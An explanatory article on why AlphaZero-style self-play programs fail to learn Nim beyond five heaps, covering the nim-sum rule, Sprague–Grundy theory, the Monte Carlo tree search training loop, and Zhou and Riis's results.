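# Why AlphaZero-style self-play struggles to learn Nim

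## Nim, its winning rule and the question the study asked

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Bei Zhou, a research associate at Imperial College London, and Søren Riis, a reader in computer science at Queen Mary University of London, trained programs of the same kind on Nim, a children's game of taking matches from heaps. Their study appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in March 2026. Although Nim has an exact winning rule that anyone can apply with pencil and paper, the programs chose moves clearly better than chance with five heaps but hardly better than chance with seven.

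Zhou and Riis posted the first version of *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* on the preprint server arXiv in May 2022 and the sixth in January 2026. The journal version came out in March 2026, almost four years after the first preprint. A press release from Queen Mary University of London, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), followed on 13 March. In it, the university said that the result does not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) had already turned to the theory behind the failure and asked what a network would need in order to play Nim properly.

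### The rules

A Nim position is a row of heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing any number of counters, but at least one, from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. In a common version, the player who takes the last counter loses. Zhou and Riis did not use this version, and its correct strategy differs only near the very end. Nim has no draws, chance or hidden information, and the game must end because every turn leaves fewer counters.

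The notation [1,3,5] means three heaps of those sizes. In a move such as c4, the letter identifies the heap, counting from the left, and the number gives the counters removed, so c4 turns [1,3,5] into [1,3,1]. Zhou and Riis's five-heap game starts at [1,3,5,7,9], their six-heap game adds a heap of 11, and their seven-heap game adds a further heap of 13. A heap of nine allows nine different removals, so a board has as many legal moves as counters, which gives 25, 36 and 49 moves for the three starting boards.

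Nim with one or two heaps can be solved without any theory. With one heap, the player to move wins by taking all of it. With two equal heaps, the player to move loses if the opponent plays correctly, because the opponent can copy every removal in the other heap and so always has a reply. With two unequal heaps, the player to move therefore wins by reducing the larger heap to the size of the smaller one.

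With three heaps, it is no longer obvious what to copy. In [3,4,5], players can still use the copying idea if they split each heap into powers of two: 3 is 2+1, 4 is 4, and 5 is 4+1. The two 4s pair off, as do the two 1s. The 2 has no partner, so the right move removes it from the heap of 3.

### The nim-sum

The nim-sum makes this bookkeeping exact. To find it, we write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and add them without carrying, so a column with an odd number of 1s gives 1 and a column with an even number gives 0. This operation is bitwise exclusive-or (XOR), written ⊕. For [3,4,5] the sum looks like this:

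| Heap | Counters | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 2. A winning move brings it to zero by changing a heap of size x into one of size x ⊕ 2. The heap of three would become 3 ⊕ 2 = 1, the heap of four would become 6, and the heap of five would become 7. Players can only remove counters, so the last two changes are illegal. The only winning move among the twelve legal ones is therefore a2, which takes two counters from the heap of three.

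The board is now [1,4,5], with nim-sum zero. If the opponent removes the heap of one, the player replies c1, leaving two heaps of four. The player then wins by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other heap.

### Why the rule works

Charles Bouton, a Harvard mathematician, stated and proved the winning rule in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901), where he also gave the game its present name. A position is winning if the player about to move can force a win, and losing if that player cannot. (The literature calls these N-positions and P-positions, because the next or the previous player wins.) Bouton's rule is that the losing positions are exactly those with nim-sum zero. The proof takes two steps.

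First, every move from a position with nim-sum zero makes the nim-sum nonzero. When the nim-sum is zero, each binary column has an even number of 1s. A move changes the size of one heap, so it flips at least one binary digit of that size. No other heap changes, so the number of 1s in that digit's column goes up or down by one and becomes odd.

Second, from any position with a nonzero nim-sum, some move brings the nim-sum back to zero. Some heap has a 1 in the leftmost column with an odd count of 1s, since an odd count is at least one. Flipping that heap's digits in every column with an odd count makes all the counts even. The player can make this change by removing counters, because it makes the heap smaller. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, and changes in the columns to its right can't make up for that loss. If the leftmost odd column is the eights column, for instance, the heap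 loses 8 there and regains at most 4+2+1 = 7.

A player who faces a nonzero nim-sum can therefore win by always moving to a position whose nim-sum is zero. Any move the opponent makes from there produces a nonzero nim-sum, which the player can return to zero. Every move removes counters, so the board eventually empties. The empty board has nim-sum zero, so the player who keeps returning the nim-sum to zero takes the last counter.

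The second step also shows how many winning moves there are. Each heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column has exactly one, and the other heaps have none, so a winning position always has an odd number of winning moves. The position [1,3,5,7,9] has one, e9, which removes the entire largest heap. The seven-heap starting board has three among its 49 possible moves.

### Parity

The parity of a string of bits (0s and 1s) is whether the number of 1s in it is odd or even. Each binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column: the ones digit is 1 when an odd number of heaps have a 1 in the ones column, and likewise for the twos column and so on. Playing Nim perfectly therefore means getting several parities right at once, each taken across the whole board.

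Riis used a family of positions that isolates this one element of the game. Each position has a heap of two counters and a long row of places, each either empty or holding a single counter. The only winning move is always in the heap of two. If the number of single counters is even, the player must take both counters from that heap; if it is odd, the player must take only one. From [2,1,1] the winning move is a2, and from [2,1,1,1] it is a1. The same rule applies with a hundred single counters, but the player has to know whether there are a hundred or ninety-nine.

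To judge a Nim position, a player needs the exact size of every heap. In chess, a stray pawn on the far side of the board often makes no difference to who is winning, and a player who counts material slightly wrong may still choose well. In Nim, adding one counter to any heap of a losing position makes it a winning one, because the addition changes at least one binary digit of that heap's size. For example, [1,2,3] is lost for the player to move, but [1,2,4] is won. Boards that look very different can also have the same outcome, as with [5,5], [1,2,3] and [2,4,6], which are all losing positions. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an interactive page by Riis where visitors can play against a nearly perfect opponent, gives this mismatch between a board's appearance and its outcome as one reason why a network that tries to link the look of a board directly to a move can struggle.

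### Impartial games and the Sprague–Grundy theorem

Nim is useful for testing a learning method beyond the game itself because of its place among impartial games, which are two-player games where both players have the same legal moves from every position. Chess and Go are partisan games, where the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. In chess, for example, White may not move Black's pieces. In an impartial game the players share the pieces, as they share the heaps in Nim.

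In the 1930s Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently found what is now called the Sprague–Grundy theorem. It covers impartial games that must end after finitely many moves and in which a player with no legal move loses. By the theorem, each position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, whose size is the position's Grundy value. Riis spelled out what "equivalent" means: if the position is one component of a larger game, in which a player moves in exactly one component per turn, replacing it with the Nim heap never changes who wins the larger game.

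The Grundy value of a position is defined recursively as the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the Grundy value of any position reachable in one move. A position with no moves therefore has the value 0.

In a game with one heap where a player may take only one or two counters, an empty heap has value 0. A heap of one leads only to the empty heap, so its list of reachable values is {0} and its own value is 1, the smallest number missing from the list. A heap of two leads to heaps of one and zero, so its list is {1, 0} and its value is 2. A heap of three leads to heaps of two and one, so its list is {2, 1} and its value is 0. The values continue to cycle through 0, 1 and 2 as the heap grows. The losing positions are the heaps with value 0, which are the multiples of three, so the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three every time. In ordinary Nim, a heap of n leads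 to every size from 0 to n−1, so the same recursion gives each heap a value equal to its size.

The Grundy value of a combined game is the nim-sum of its components' Grundy values. For example, a heap of four from the take-one-or-two game has value 1, and an ordinary Nim heap of five has value 5. Together they have value 1 ⊕ 5 = 4, which is not zero, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to cut the Nim heap to one counter, which makes the two values equal.

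So a learner that cannot handle nim-sums will struggle whenever an impartial game breaks up into many independent parts. Even for players who know the rule, some impartial games are harder than Nim because, as Riis pointed out, the Grundy value of a single component can be hard to compute. Other impartial games involve no large parity at all, so how far the trouble with Nim carries over to impartial games in general is a separate question.

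### What a solved game is good for

Machines that play Nim well existed before general-purpose electronic computers. Westinghouse showed one, the Nimatron, at the New York World's Fair in 1940, and very few visitors beat it. Its engineers had built the strategy into the machine, so it taught people little about learning. Nim becomes an interesting test when the designer withholds the rule and a program has to look for good play by itself.

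Nim has an advantage over chess and Go for that purpose. A chess program's rating reflects how often it beats other players, and all of them may share a weakness that none of them exploits. Nobody has a complete table of correct chess moves to check the program against. In Nim, a few lines of code serve as an oracle, an exact solver that gives the right move or the winning side for any position, so a researcher can mark every choice a program makes as right or wrong. Queen Mary University of London described this use in its announcement, where Riis observed that self-play can make a program competitive while it still misses the best move in many positions.

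The boards in the study are also small enough for their positions to be counted. Starting from [1,3,5,7,9], the first heap can hold 0 or 1 counters, the second 0 to 3, and so on, which makes 2×4×6×8×10 = 3,840 positions. Whatever the first four heaps hold, exactly one size of the fifth heap brings the nim-sum to zero, so 384 positions, or one in ten, are losing. The seven-heap board has 645,120 positions, of which about 6 percent are losing. Because of this imbalance, a program that declared every five-heap position a win for the player to move would be right nine times out of ten on test positions drawn evenly from the whole board, without having learned anything. Choosing a move is a more demanding test in winning positions, but it tests nothing in losing positions, where all moves are equally bad.

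### Friedman's challenge

The logician Harvey Friedman had put the problem to AI researchers some years earlier. He formulated it around 1 March 2017, after AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo had beaten top professionals at Go, and posted it that September to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. In *AI Challenge*, Friedman (2017) asked, "Can a computer figure out how to play NIM perfectly?" He added that of course nobody would give it the winning strategy, and noted that a human who knows the rule would slaughter a computer that played less than perfectly.

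Friedman was more interested in mathematics than in games. Computers already played checkers, chess and Go better than people, apparently by different methods, and he wanted a task that would force a machine to work the way people do. Discovering the strategy for Nim is a small piece of real mathematical work. Friedman thought it fair to give the computer some basic game theory, such as the idea of a game tree. He thought a huge database of games with one side playing perfectly would be unfair if the computer was meant to resemble a mathematician making the discovery, though it might be worth exploring what such a database would do. He also proposed two warm-up exercises that he expected to be easy: Nim with two heaps, and the one-heap game in which players take one or two counters.

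The same day, Joe Shipman, another member of the list, called Nim "a superb test case" in a reply that Mossakowski (2017) quoted in full in *AI Challenge*. His reason was that correct play depends on a global criterion that is very sensitive to any local change. Shipman wanted dozens or hundreds of heaps, to rule out exhaustive search, and he did not want the program to receive the heap sizes in binary. In a later message, *NIM/Deep Learning*, Shipman (2017) wrote that binary coding is cheating if the program can see the individual bits. The objection is fair, because giving a player the sizes in binary gives away half of Bouton's idea. Zhou and Riis instead showed their programs each heap as a row of marks, one for each counter.

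Shipman was replying to a letter from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which Friedman had forwarded to the list. In a quick experiment, Schulman had trained neural networks directly on the nim-sum, supplying the correct answer for every example, with inputs of up to ten heaps written as five-bit binary numbers. He tried two network designs and both learned the task without trouble, one about five times faster than the other. Schulman thought learning the strategy purely from self-play would be much less direct and would probably take a huge number of sample games, but he wrote "I see no fundamental reason why it wouldn't work", provided the network could approximate the nim-sum. He saw the ultimate challenge as a network that would search for the mathematical rule and verify it. Shipman expected the problem to be difficult if the bits were not visible, but guessed that DeepMind could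 probably solve it the way it had solved Go.

Schulman's experiment left Friedman's question open because its networks were trained on correct answers and received the heap sizes in binary. A program learning by self-play has only the results of its own games, which it plays badly at first. It can fail at Nim because its network can't compute the parities or because the training doesn't teach the network to compute them. Much of the argument over Zhou and Riis's result is about which of these causes the failure.

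In February 2022, Friedman returned to the subject in *Regarding Deep Learning/NIM* (Friedman, 2022). He guessed that the programs that did so well at chess and Go would probably not play Nim perfectly. He suggested testing this by starting with two heaps, where a program should learn the strategy very quickly, then trying three, four, five and six to find where it stops playing perfectly. Zhou and Riis posted the first version of their paper three months later. The published version also increases the number of heaps step by step, from five to six to seven.

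## How the Nim program learns by playing itself

Zhou and Riis wrote their own implementation of AlphaZero for Nim because the open-source implementations had no way to rate each version of the program against its predecessors or check its moves against the nim-sum. They used the nim-sum only to grade moves, not to train the program.

OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, the documentation of an open-source version of the algorithm, describes a loop in which a tree search relies on a neural network's output and generates that network's training data. A small example is enough to show one pass through this loop.

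### From a position to priors and a value

The network takes a position as input and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for every move, called the prior. The program sets the priors of illegal moves to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. The second output is the value, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move, where 1 means a certain win, −1 a certain loss and 0 an even chance. Researchers refer to a policy network and a value network, but in AlphaZero and the Nim program the two share most of their layers and separate only at the end.

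For example, the position [1,2] has three legal moves. The winning move is b1, which leaves two equal heaps. The move a1 leaves a heap of two and b2 leaves a heap of one, and after either move the opponent takes the remaining heap and wins. Training begins with random weights, so a new network's outputs don't yet reflect any of this. Suppose its priors are 0.50 for a1, 0.20 for b1 and 0.30 for b2, and its value for the position is −0.1, slightly worse than even.

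### The tree search

Before choosing a move, the program runs a fixed number of simulations. If it just played the move with the highest prior, it would lose here. The simulations build a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move the program has tried. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

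In the selection phase the program walks down the tree from the root, picking a move at each position, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. At each step it picks the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is a move from it. Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that took move a from s, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. P(s,a) is the prior. N(s,a) counts how often the search has taken the move, and Σ N(s,b) is the sum of those counts over every available move b. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

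The second part is the exploration term. It grows with the prior, so the search first tries moves to which the network assigns a high probability. It shrinks as a move is visited more often, so the search turns to other moves if that one turns out badly. The square root makes the term grow slowly for moves that aren't being visited, so the search eventually tries them again.

Suppose the search from [1,2] has run 16 simulations, with the invented results below, and c is 0.25. The square root of 16 is 4, so the exploration term for a1 is 0.25 × 0.50 × 4 / 10 = 0.05.

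| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| b1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| b2 | 0.30 | 6 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

The search selects a1 for the tenth time, although that move loses. If c were 1.25, the exploration terms would be five times as large, and the search would select b1 instead, with a score of 0.52 against 0.35 for a1.

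The program next expands the tree by adding the new position, then evaluates that position by running the network to get its priors and value. If the game is over there, it uses the actual result instead. Each simulation therefore needs at most one call to the network, so a search of 50 simulations uses at most 50 network evaluations.

In the backup phase, the program carries that value back up the path and updates the average at each step. A position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the sign of the value flips each time. Suppose the tenth visit to a1 ends in a value of −0.6 for the player at the root. The average for a1 drops from 0.10 to (9 × 0.10 − 0.6) / 10 = 0.03, its score falls to 0.08, and the next simulation goes to b1. On a board this small, the search would soon reach the empty table by every route, and the real results would outweigh the network's estimates.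 On a board with dozens of counters, most simulations stop long before the end of the game, so their values are the network's estimates.

### The move, the result and the retraining

When the simulations run out, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a probability of playing it. It raises each count to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and divides by the sum of the results. At τ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visits, so 12 visits to a1, 34 to b1 and 4 to b2 become 24, 68 and 8 percent. As τ approaches 0, the program almost always chooses the most visited move. The program then makes the move, switches sides and searches again from the new position, using the same network for both players, until the heaps are empty.

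The finished game supplies training examples, one for each position that occurred. An example consists of the position, the search's visit frequencies and the result, which is 1 if the player to move at that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, combined two errors in one training objective:

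loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result, v the network's value, π(a) the search's frequency for a move and p(a) the network's prior for it. The full objective also adds a small penalty on large weights. In the example, v was −0.1, so if the player at [1,2] went on to win, the first part is (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21. The second part, the cross-entropy, is about 1.36 with the old priors and would reach its minimum, about 0.81, if the priors matched the search frequencies of 24, 68 and 8 percent. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce both parts, so b1's prior will be higher than 0.20 in the next search from [1,2].

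The updated network then plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, let a new network take over only after it had won more than 55 percent of its games against the best previous one. Silver and colleagues dropped that test in AlphaZero and updated a single network continually.

### Why the loop normally improves itself

The network learns which moves are good only from the search. Although the search depends on the network, this works because the search usually plays better than the network alone. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) measured the difference for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which searches with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. In Go, the network played much better with longer searches, and the advantage persisted throughout training. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man,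 the advantage was smaller, but the program still played consistently better with search than without. A network that learns to imitate its own search therefore becomes a better player, and it then guides a better search.

Part of the search's advantage comes from averaging. Silver and colleagues argued that a neural network makes spurious errors in judging positions, and that these tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions in a branch of the tree. In an idealised case where the errors are independent, if a network picks the right winner 55 percent of the time, the majority of 101 judgements is right about 84 percent of the time. If it picks the right winner 50 percent of the time, the majority is also right 50 percent of the time, however many judgements the search collects. Real evaluations in one search come from one network and share many of its mistakes, so the true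 gain is smaller, but it still depends on the network being better than chance.

A network with random weights judges positions no better than chance. The first reliable information comes from the end of the game, where the rules determine who has won. A search from a single heap immediately finds that taking everything wins. Once the network has learned to rate single heaps as wins, a search that reaches one can use that rating without playing on, which makes positions one move earlier easier to judge. Knowledge can spread backwards through the game this way as long as the network, at each stage, does somewhat better than chance on positions that the search cannot play to the end.

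Zhou and Riis wrote that if the priors favour losing moves, the search spends its simulations on those moves and produces poor visit frequencies for training. The network then learns little from them, and the next search is no better guided. They added that with a large enough tree, such a search can do worse than one that tries every move in turn. They also considered Gumbel AlphaZero, a 2021 variant designed so that the search consistently improves the priors. But its training targets still depend on the value network, and they doubted that it would do better on a large enough Nim board.

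### Why the early labels are noisy

The value network learns from results, and a result says who won the game without saying who deserved to. Here is a short game between two weak players, A and B, from the losing position [1,2,3]:

| Position | To move | Move played | Label from the result | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | A | c3 | 1 | −1 |
| [1,2,0] | B | b2 | −1 | 1 |
| [1,0,0] | A | a1 | 1 | 1 |

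Player A had no winning move in the first position, but B replied with b2 instead of the winning b1, and A took the last counter. The program labels every position that A faced as a win and every position that B faced as a loss, which makes two of the three labels wrong.

A player in a winning position can either keep the win or give it to the opponent. The label on a position is correct if the win is given away an even number of times from that point on, and wrong otherwise. On the five-heap starting board, only one of the 25 moves keeps the win, so a player who moves at random gives it away 24 times in 25. When two such players play each other, the win changes hands many times, so the label on an early position is weak evidence of whether that position is winning.

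Labels become more accurate as play improves, though slowly for positions far from the end. Suppose that n winning positions remain and that the player to move in each gives the win away with probability q, independently of the others. The label is then right with probability (1 + (1 − 2q)ⁿ) / 2. With q at 30 percent, the label is right 70 percent of the time when one such position remains, 58 percent when two remain and 51 percent when four remain. If the players improve until q is 5 percent, the label is right 83 percent of the time when four remain.

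Chess and Go programs also start with noisy labels. But a beginner with an extra queen still wins more often than one without, so over many games the labels tend to be right and a network can learn the pattern. Parity gives a network much less of a pattern to learn.

### The settings of the Nim study

Zhou and Riis trained a separate program for each of three boards, and every training game began from the full starting position:

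| Starting board | Legal first moves | Possible positions | Input length | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,5,7,9] | 25 | 3,840 | 29 | 50 |
| [1,3,5,7,9,11] | 36 | 46,080 | 41 | 60 |
| [1,3,5,7,9,11,13] | 49 | 645,120 | 55 | 100 |

The input is a list of numbers with a 1 for each counter on the board, a 0 for each counter already removed and a −1 between neighbouring heaps. The full board [1,3,5] would be 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The move c4 would change four of the last five 1s to 0s and leave the length of the list unchanged. The five-heap board needs 29 numbers, 25 for counters and four for separators.

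The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a list one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. Zhou and Riis chose it because an LSTM can compute parity exactly. It has a single layer of width 128, meaning its memory consists of 128 numbers, followed by two heads, or output stages. The policy head has one output per possible removal, and a softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities. The preprint gives this head 48 outputs for the seven-heap board, but elsewhere correctly counts 49 moves. The value head has a single output, which a tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. All three boards use the same design because Zhou and Riis found that a bigger model did worse and tended to make training unstable.

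Two further settings keep the program from always playing the same game. One is noise at the root of the search. Before each search in training, the program replaces the prior P of every move at the root with 0.75 × P + 0.25 × η, where the η values are random numbers that add up to 1 across the moves. A move with a prior of only 0.02 that draws an η of 0.60 enters the search with 0.165, which is high enough to be explored properly. The random numbers come from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α, and a small α puts most of the noise on a few moves. Zhou and Riis set α to 0.35, which worked better in practice than the 0.5 they thought theory called for.

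The other setting is the temperature, τ. It is 1 for the first three moves of a training game, so the program picks each move at random in proportion to its visit count. After that, it always plays the most visited move. Games between random players last about 10 moves with five heaps, 13 with six and 16 with seven, so three moves are a sizable part of the game. Zhou and Riis switched off both the noise and the random choice when they evaluated the program.

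After every 100 games, the program trained its network on the positions from those games. The learning curves run to about 500 training iterations. If each iteration used one batch of 100 games, the program played roughly 50,000 games on each board.

### The scale beside DeepMind's runs

The Nim program follows the same steps as AlphaZero on a far smaller scale.

| | Nim study | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
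| Simulations per move | 50, 60 or 100 | 800 |
| Training games | roughly 50,000 per board | 44 million (chess), 24 million (shogi), 21 million (Go) |
| Network | one LSTM layer of width 128 | 20 residual blocks with 256 filters |
| Positions shown at once | 1 | 8 |
| Hardware | 8 CPUs and 1 GPU | 5,000 TPUs for play, 64 for training |
| Exploration constant c₁ | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A residual block is a pair of layers with a shortcut around them, and the filters in these layers detect local patterns on a grid. The twenty blocks contain about 23.6 million weights in their main layers, compared with about 66,000 in the recurrent connections of the LSTM. Silver and colleagues used TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and trained each network for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions at a time, or nearly 2.9 billion training examples per game. Those runs took between 9 and 34 hours. The seven-heap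 Nim run took roughly 200 hours, much of it spent rating the program against its earlier versions. According to the study's code repository, *Impartial Games*, posted by the account sagebei, the GPU was an NVIDIA A100.

Nim boards are also far smaller than chess or Go boards, so the raw number of games exaggerates the difference. If games lasted as long as those between random players, 50,000 games on the five-heap board would include about 500,000 positions, an average of 130 visits to each possible position. The average falls to about 14 on the six-heap board and just over one on the seven-heap board. The visits are very uneven, since every game includes the starting position but most mid-game positions turn up rarely. A seven-heap position therefore seldom has many other labels to correct a noisy one.

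Accounting for the number of legal moves also changes how the search budgets compare. One hundred simulations over 49 legal moves is about two per move. AlphaZero's 800 simulations also come to about two per move over the 362 possible first moves in Go, counting a pass, but 40 per move over the 20 possible first moves in chess. Zhou and Riis chose 100 simulations for seven heaps to rule out too little search as an explanation. A small budget need not prevent learning. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pac-Man even with fewer simulations per move than the game has actions, though it improved faster with more simulations.

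The exploration constant needs a closer look, because the Nim program does not use a fixed c. Zhou and Riis first tried fixed values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, of which 1.5 had served well in ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero. All of them worked poorly for Nim. They then adopted the formula from the MuZero paper, in which the constant grows with the total number of visits:

c = c₁ + log((Σ N(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)

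Both programs set c₂ to 19,652. With 100 visits the logarithm is about 0.005, so c nearly equals c₁ during training. After four million visits the logarithm would be about 5.4 and would make up most of c. Zhou and Riis set c₁ to 0.25, while Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1.25 and said their constants for board games were the same as AlphaZero's.

The two constants differ by a factor of five, but the effective difference is larger because the programs use different value scales. MuZero's search keeps values between 0 and 1, whereas the Nim study describes values between −1 and 1. The second range is twice as wide, which doubles every difference in average value, so 1.25 in MuZero corresponds to 2.5 in the Nim program. Relative to the values, the Nim search therefore gives the exploration term about a tenth of the weight it has in MuZero. Published constants vary between programs. *Improving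 Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) tested a Go program with constants of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and found low constants like these consistent with those in other self-taught Go programs.

The root noise is closer to DeepMind's. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. (Zhou and Riis print the Go value as 0.003.)

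Zhou and Riis reported that the exploration constant significantly affected performance, but that adjusting the settings did little to remove the underlying difficulty. Both can be true if better settings raise the scores without changing what happens as heaps are added. They presented their configuration as the best they had found, and acknowledged that they could not try every combination and that a sound method can fail in a new implementation.

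## What the programs learned on five, six and seven heaps

A program can win its games without knowing the right move in most positions, so Zhou and Riis graded theirs by two standards. They call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the usual starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position that can arise in play. They compare a champion to a fighter who is superb on the savanna and hopeless in the jungle. A champion's weakness in some positions doesn't matter if it can always steer the game away from them.

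### Champion and expert

The terms "champion" and "expert" follow an older distinction between weakly and strongly solved games. A game is weakly solved when there is a known strategy that secures the best result from the starting position, and a champion plays at that level. A game is strongly solved when the best move is known in every position that can arise, as it is in Nim through Bouton's rule. An expert plays as well as a strong solution requires.

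DeepMind judged AlphaZero as a champion, that is, by its results in games of chess, shogi and Go played from the normal starting position. Nobody trained it on composed chess problems, whose positions rarely occur in real games, and Zhou and Riis were not surprised that programs of this kind can struggle with them.

A champion needs to know less than an expert, and how much less depends on how far the winning side can limit which positions arise. On the five-heap board, the winning first move, e9, leaves [1,3,5,7], so the rest of the game stays within the 384 positions of a four-heap board. Of those, 48 are losing. A champion who moves first needs a correct move in at most 337 positions (the other 336 and the starting position), while an expert needs one in all 3,456 winning positions.

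With more heaps, the first move leaves more positions in reach. On six heaps the most restrictive winning move, b2, leaves 23,040, half of all positions. On seven heaps it is g11, which leaves 138,240, or about a fifth. Later moves narrow the game further, but a champion on these boards still has to handle far more positions than on five heaps. Zhou and Riis thought it plausible, but left it to others to prove, that in some games nobody can become a champion without also becoming an expert, because the winning side cannot keep the game within positions it knows.

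### One heap of two beside many heaps of one

Their clearest example of a champion who is not an expert uses the positions described earlier, with one heap of two and a long row of single counters. With 100 single counters, the first player must take both counters from the heap of two to win. No later decision matters, because each turn removes exactly one counter and the opponent moves next, so the first player is certain to take the hundredth. A program can therefore be a champion when it moves first by memorising a single opening move.

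An expert also has to play correctly when some of the single counters are gone but the heap of two remains. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such arrangements, about 10³⁰. The program can't memorize that many, so it would have to compute the parity of the row.

Self-play gives the program little reason to learn this. Once it knows the opening, it takes from the heap of two immediately, so its training games almost never include positions where that heap is intact and many single counters are gone. In the 2022 version of their preprint, Zhou and Riis reported trying this on a board with about 15 heaps. The program became a champion after 200 rounds of training but had not become an expert after thousands. Fifteen single counters allow only 32,768 arrangements, which a computer can easily list, so the number of positions alone does not explain the failure.

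### Ratings against earlier versions

To follow each program's progress towards being a champion, Zhou and Riis used Elo ratings, the system best known from chess. Every newly trained version of a program started with 1,000 points and played against all the earlier versions. Before each game, the ratings of the two players give an expected score for player A:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. After the game, the winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where E is the winner's expected score and K is a constant that sets the largest possible change. With K at 32, a new version that beats an equally rated one gains 16 points. A version that was already 400 points ahead gains about 3 for winning and drops about 29 for losing.

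The 2022 version of the preprint sets K at 32 for players with more than 20 games and 16 for the others. The 2026 version swaps the two values, which matches the usual practice. Both versions describe the same plateau on seven heaps, so it is unclear which rule produced the published ratings. The choice affects how quickly ratings move, but probably not the broad shape of the curves.

On five heaps the rating rose quickly from the start of training. On six heaps it rose noticeably more slowly, and on seven it largely stopped rising after about 420 iterations. The curves end at about 500 iterations, so the plateau covers only the last 80 or so. That is limited evidence for a ceiling, though the accuracy figures below also support one.

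Having each of 500 versions play every earlier version once takes 124,750 rating games, more than twice as many as a program played in training. In the notes to their code, Zhou and Riis advise users to switch off the rating calculation unless they need it.

These ratings are only relative. The formula uses the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player would change nothing, and a rating from the five-heap pool cannot be compared with one from the seven-heap pool. If a pool contains only versions of one program and they all mishandle the same kind of position, none of them loses points for it.

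A rating can also rise while the program learns almost nothing about the early game. Near the end of a game, the search can play many lines out to the last counter and find the winning move without help from the network. A version that recognises a won position one or two moves sooner than earlier versions will beat them more often than not, even if they all play their opening moves at random. Zhou and Riis gave a similar explanation for the seven-heap program, saying that its network might still give the search just enough guidance to win some games.

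The researchers rated the programs against one another because no existing Nim program had an Elo rating, but a player that follows Bouton's rule would have made a good fixed opponent. All three starting boards are wins for the first player, so a champion that moves first always beats this opponent, and a program that makes even one mistake loses. On five heaps, the researchers could even have checked the program's answer to every possible reply, since this involves at most 337 positions. The rising curve on five heaps shows that the program kept improving on its earlier versions, but without such a test it doesn't show that the program became a champion.

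### How often the policy network picked a winning move

For the expert measure, Zhou and Riis used the nim-sum to check whether the move to which the policy network gave the highest probability was a winning one. They checked the moves of a policy that chose at random in the same way.

The random policy's score also changes with the board, because the share of legal moves that win changes. Every winning move leads to a losing position, so the total number of winning moves is the number of ways to reach all the losing positions. Each losing position can be reached in as many ways as there are counters missing from the full board. On five heaps, the 384 losing positions are missing 13.5 counters on average, which gives 384 × 13.5 = 5,184 winning moves across 3,456 winning positions, or 1.5 each. These are about 12 percent of all legal moves in the winning positions, compared with about 7 percent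 on seven heaps. A player who picks legal moves at random would succeed at roughly these rates.

On five heaps, the trained network did much better than the random policy. In the preprint, a lookup table scored 80 percent, about twice as high as the network, which implies that the network scored about 40 percent. The network's advantage over the random policy shrank sharply as the board grew, and on seven heaps the two were almost indistinguishable. Zhou and Riis had expected Nim to become practically unlearnable for such programs at 50 heaps or more, and were surprised to find the limit at seven.

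The preprint does not explain how this measure treats losing positions, which have no winning move. If they count as failures, a perfect network would score only 90 percent on five heaps, and a score of 40 percent would mean the network was right in 44 percent of winning positions. If any move in a losing position counts as correct, those positions contribute 10 of the 40 points, and the network was right in 33 percent of winning positions. Either figure is well above chance. The choice of rule would affect the random policy in the same way, so the finding that the network's advantage disappears on seven heaps holds under either rule.

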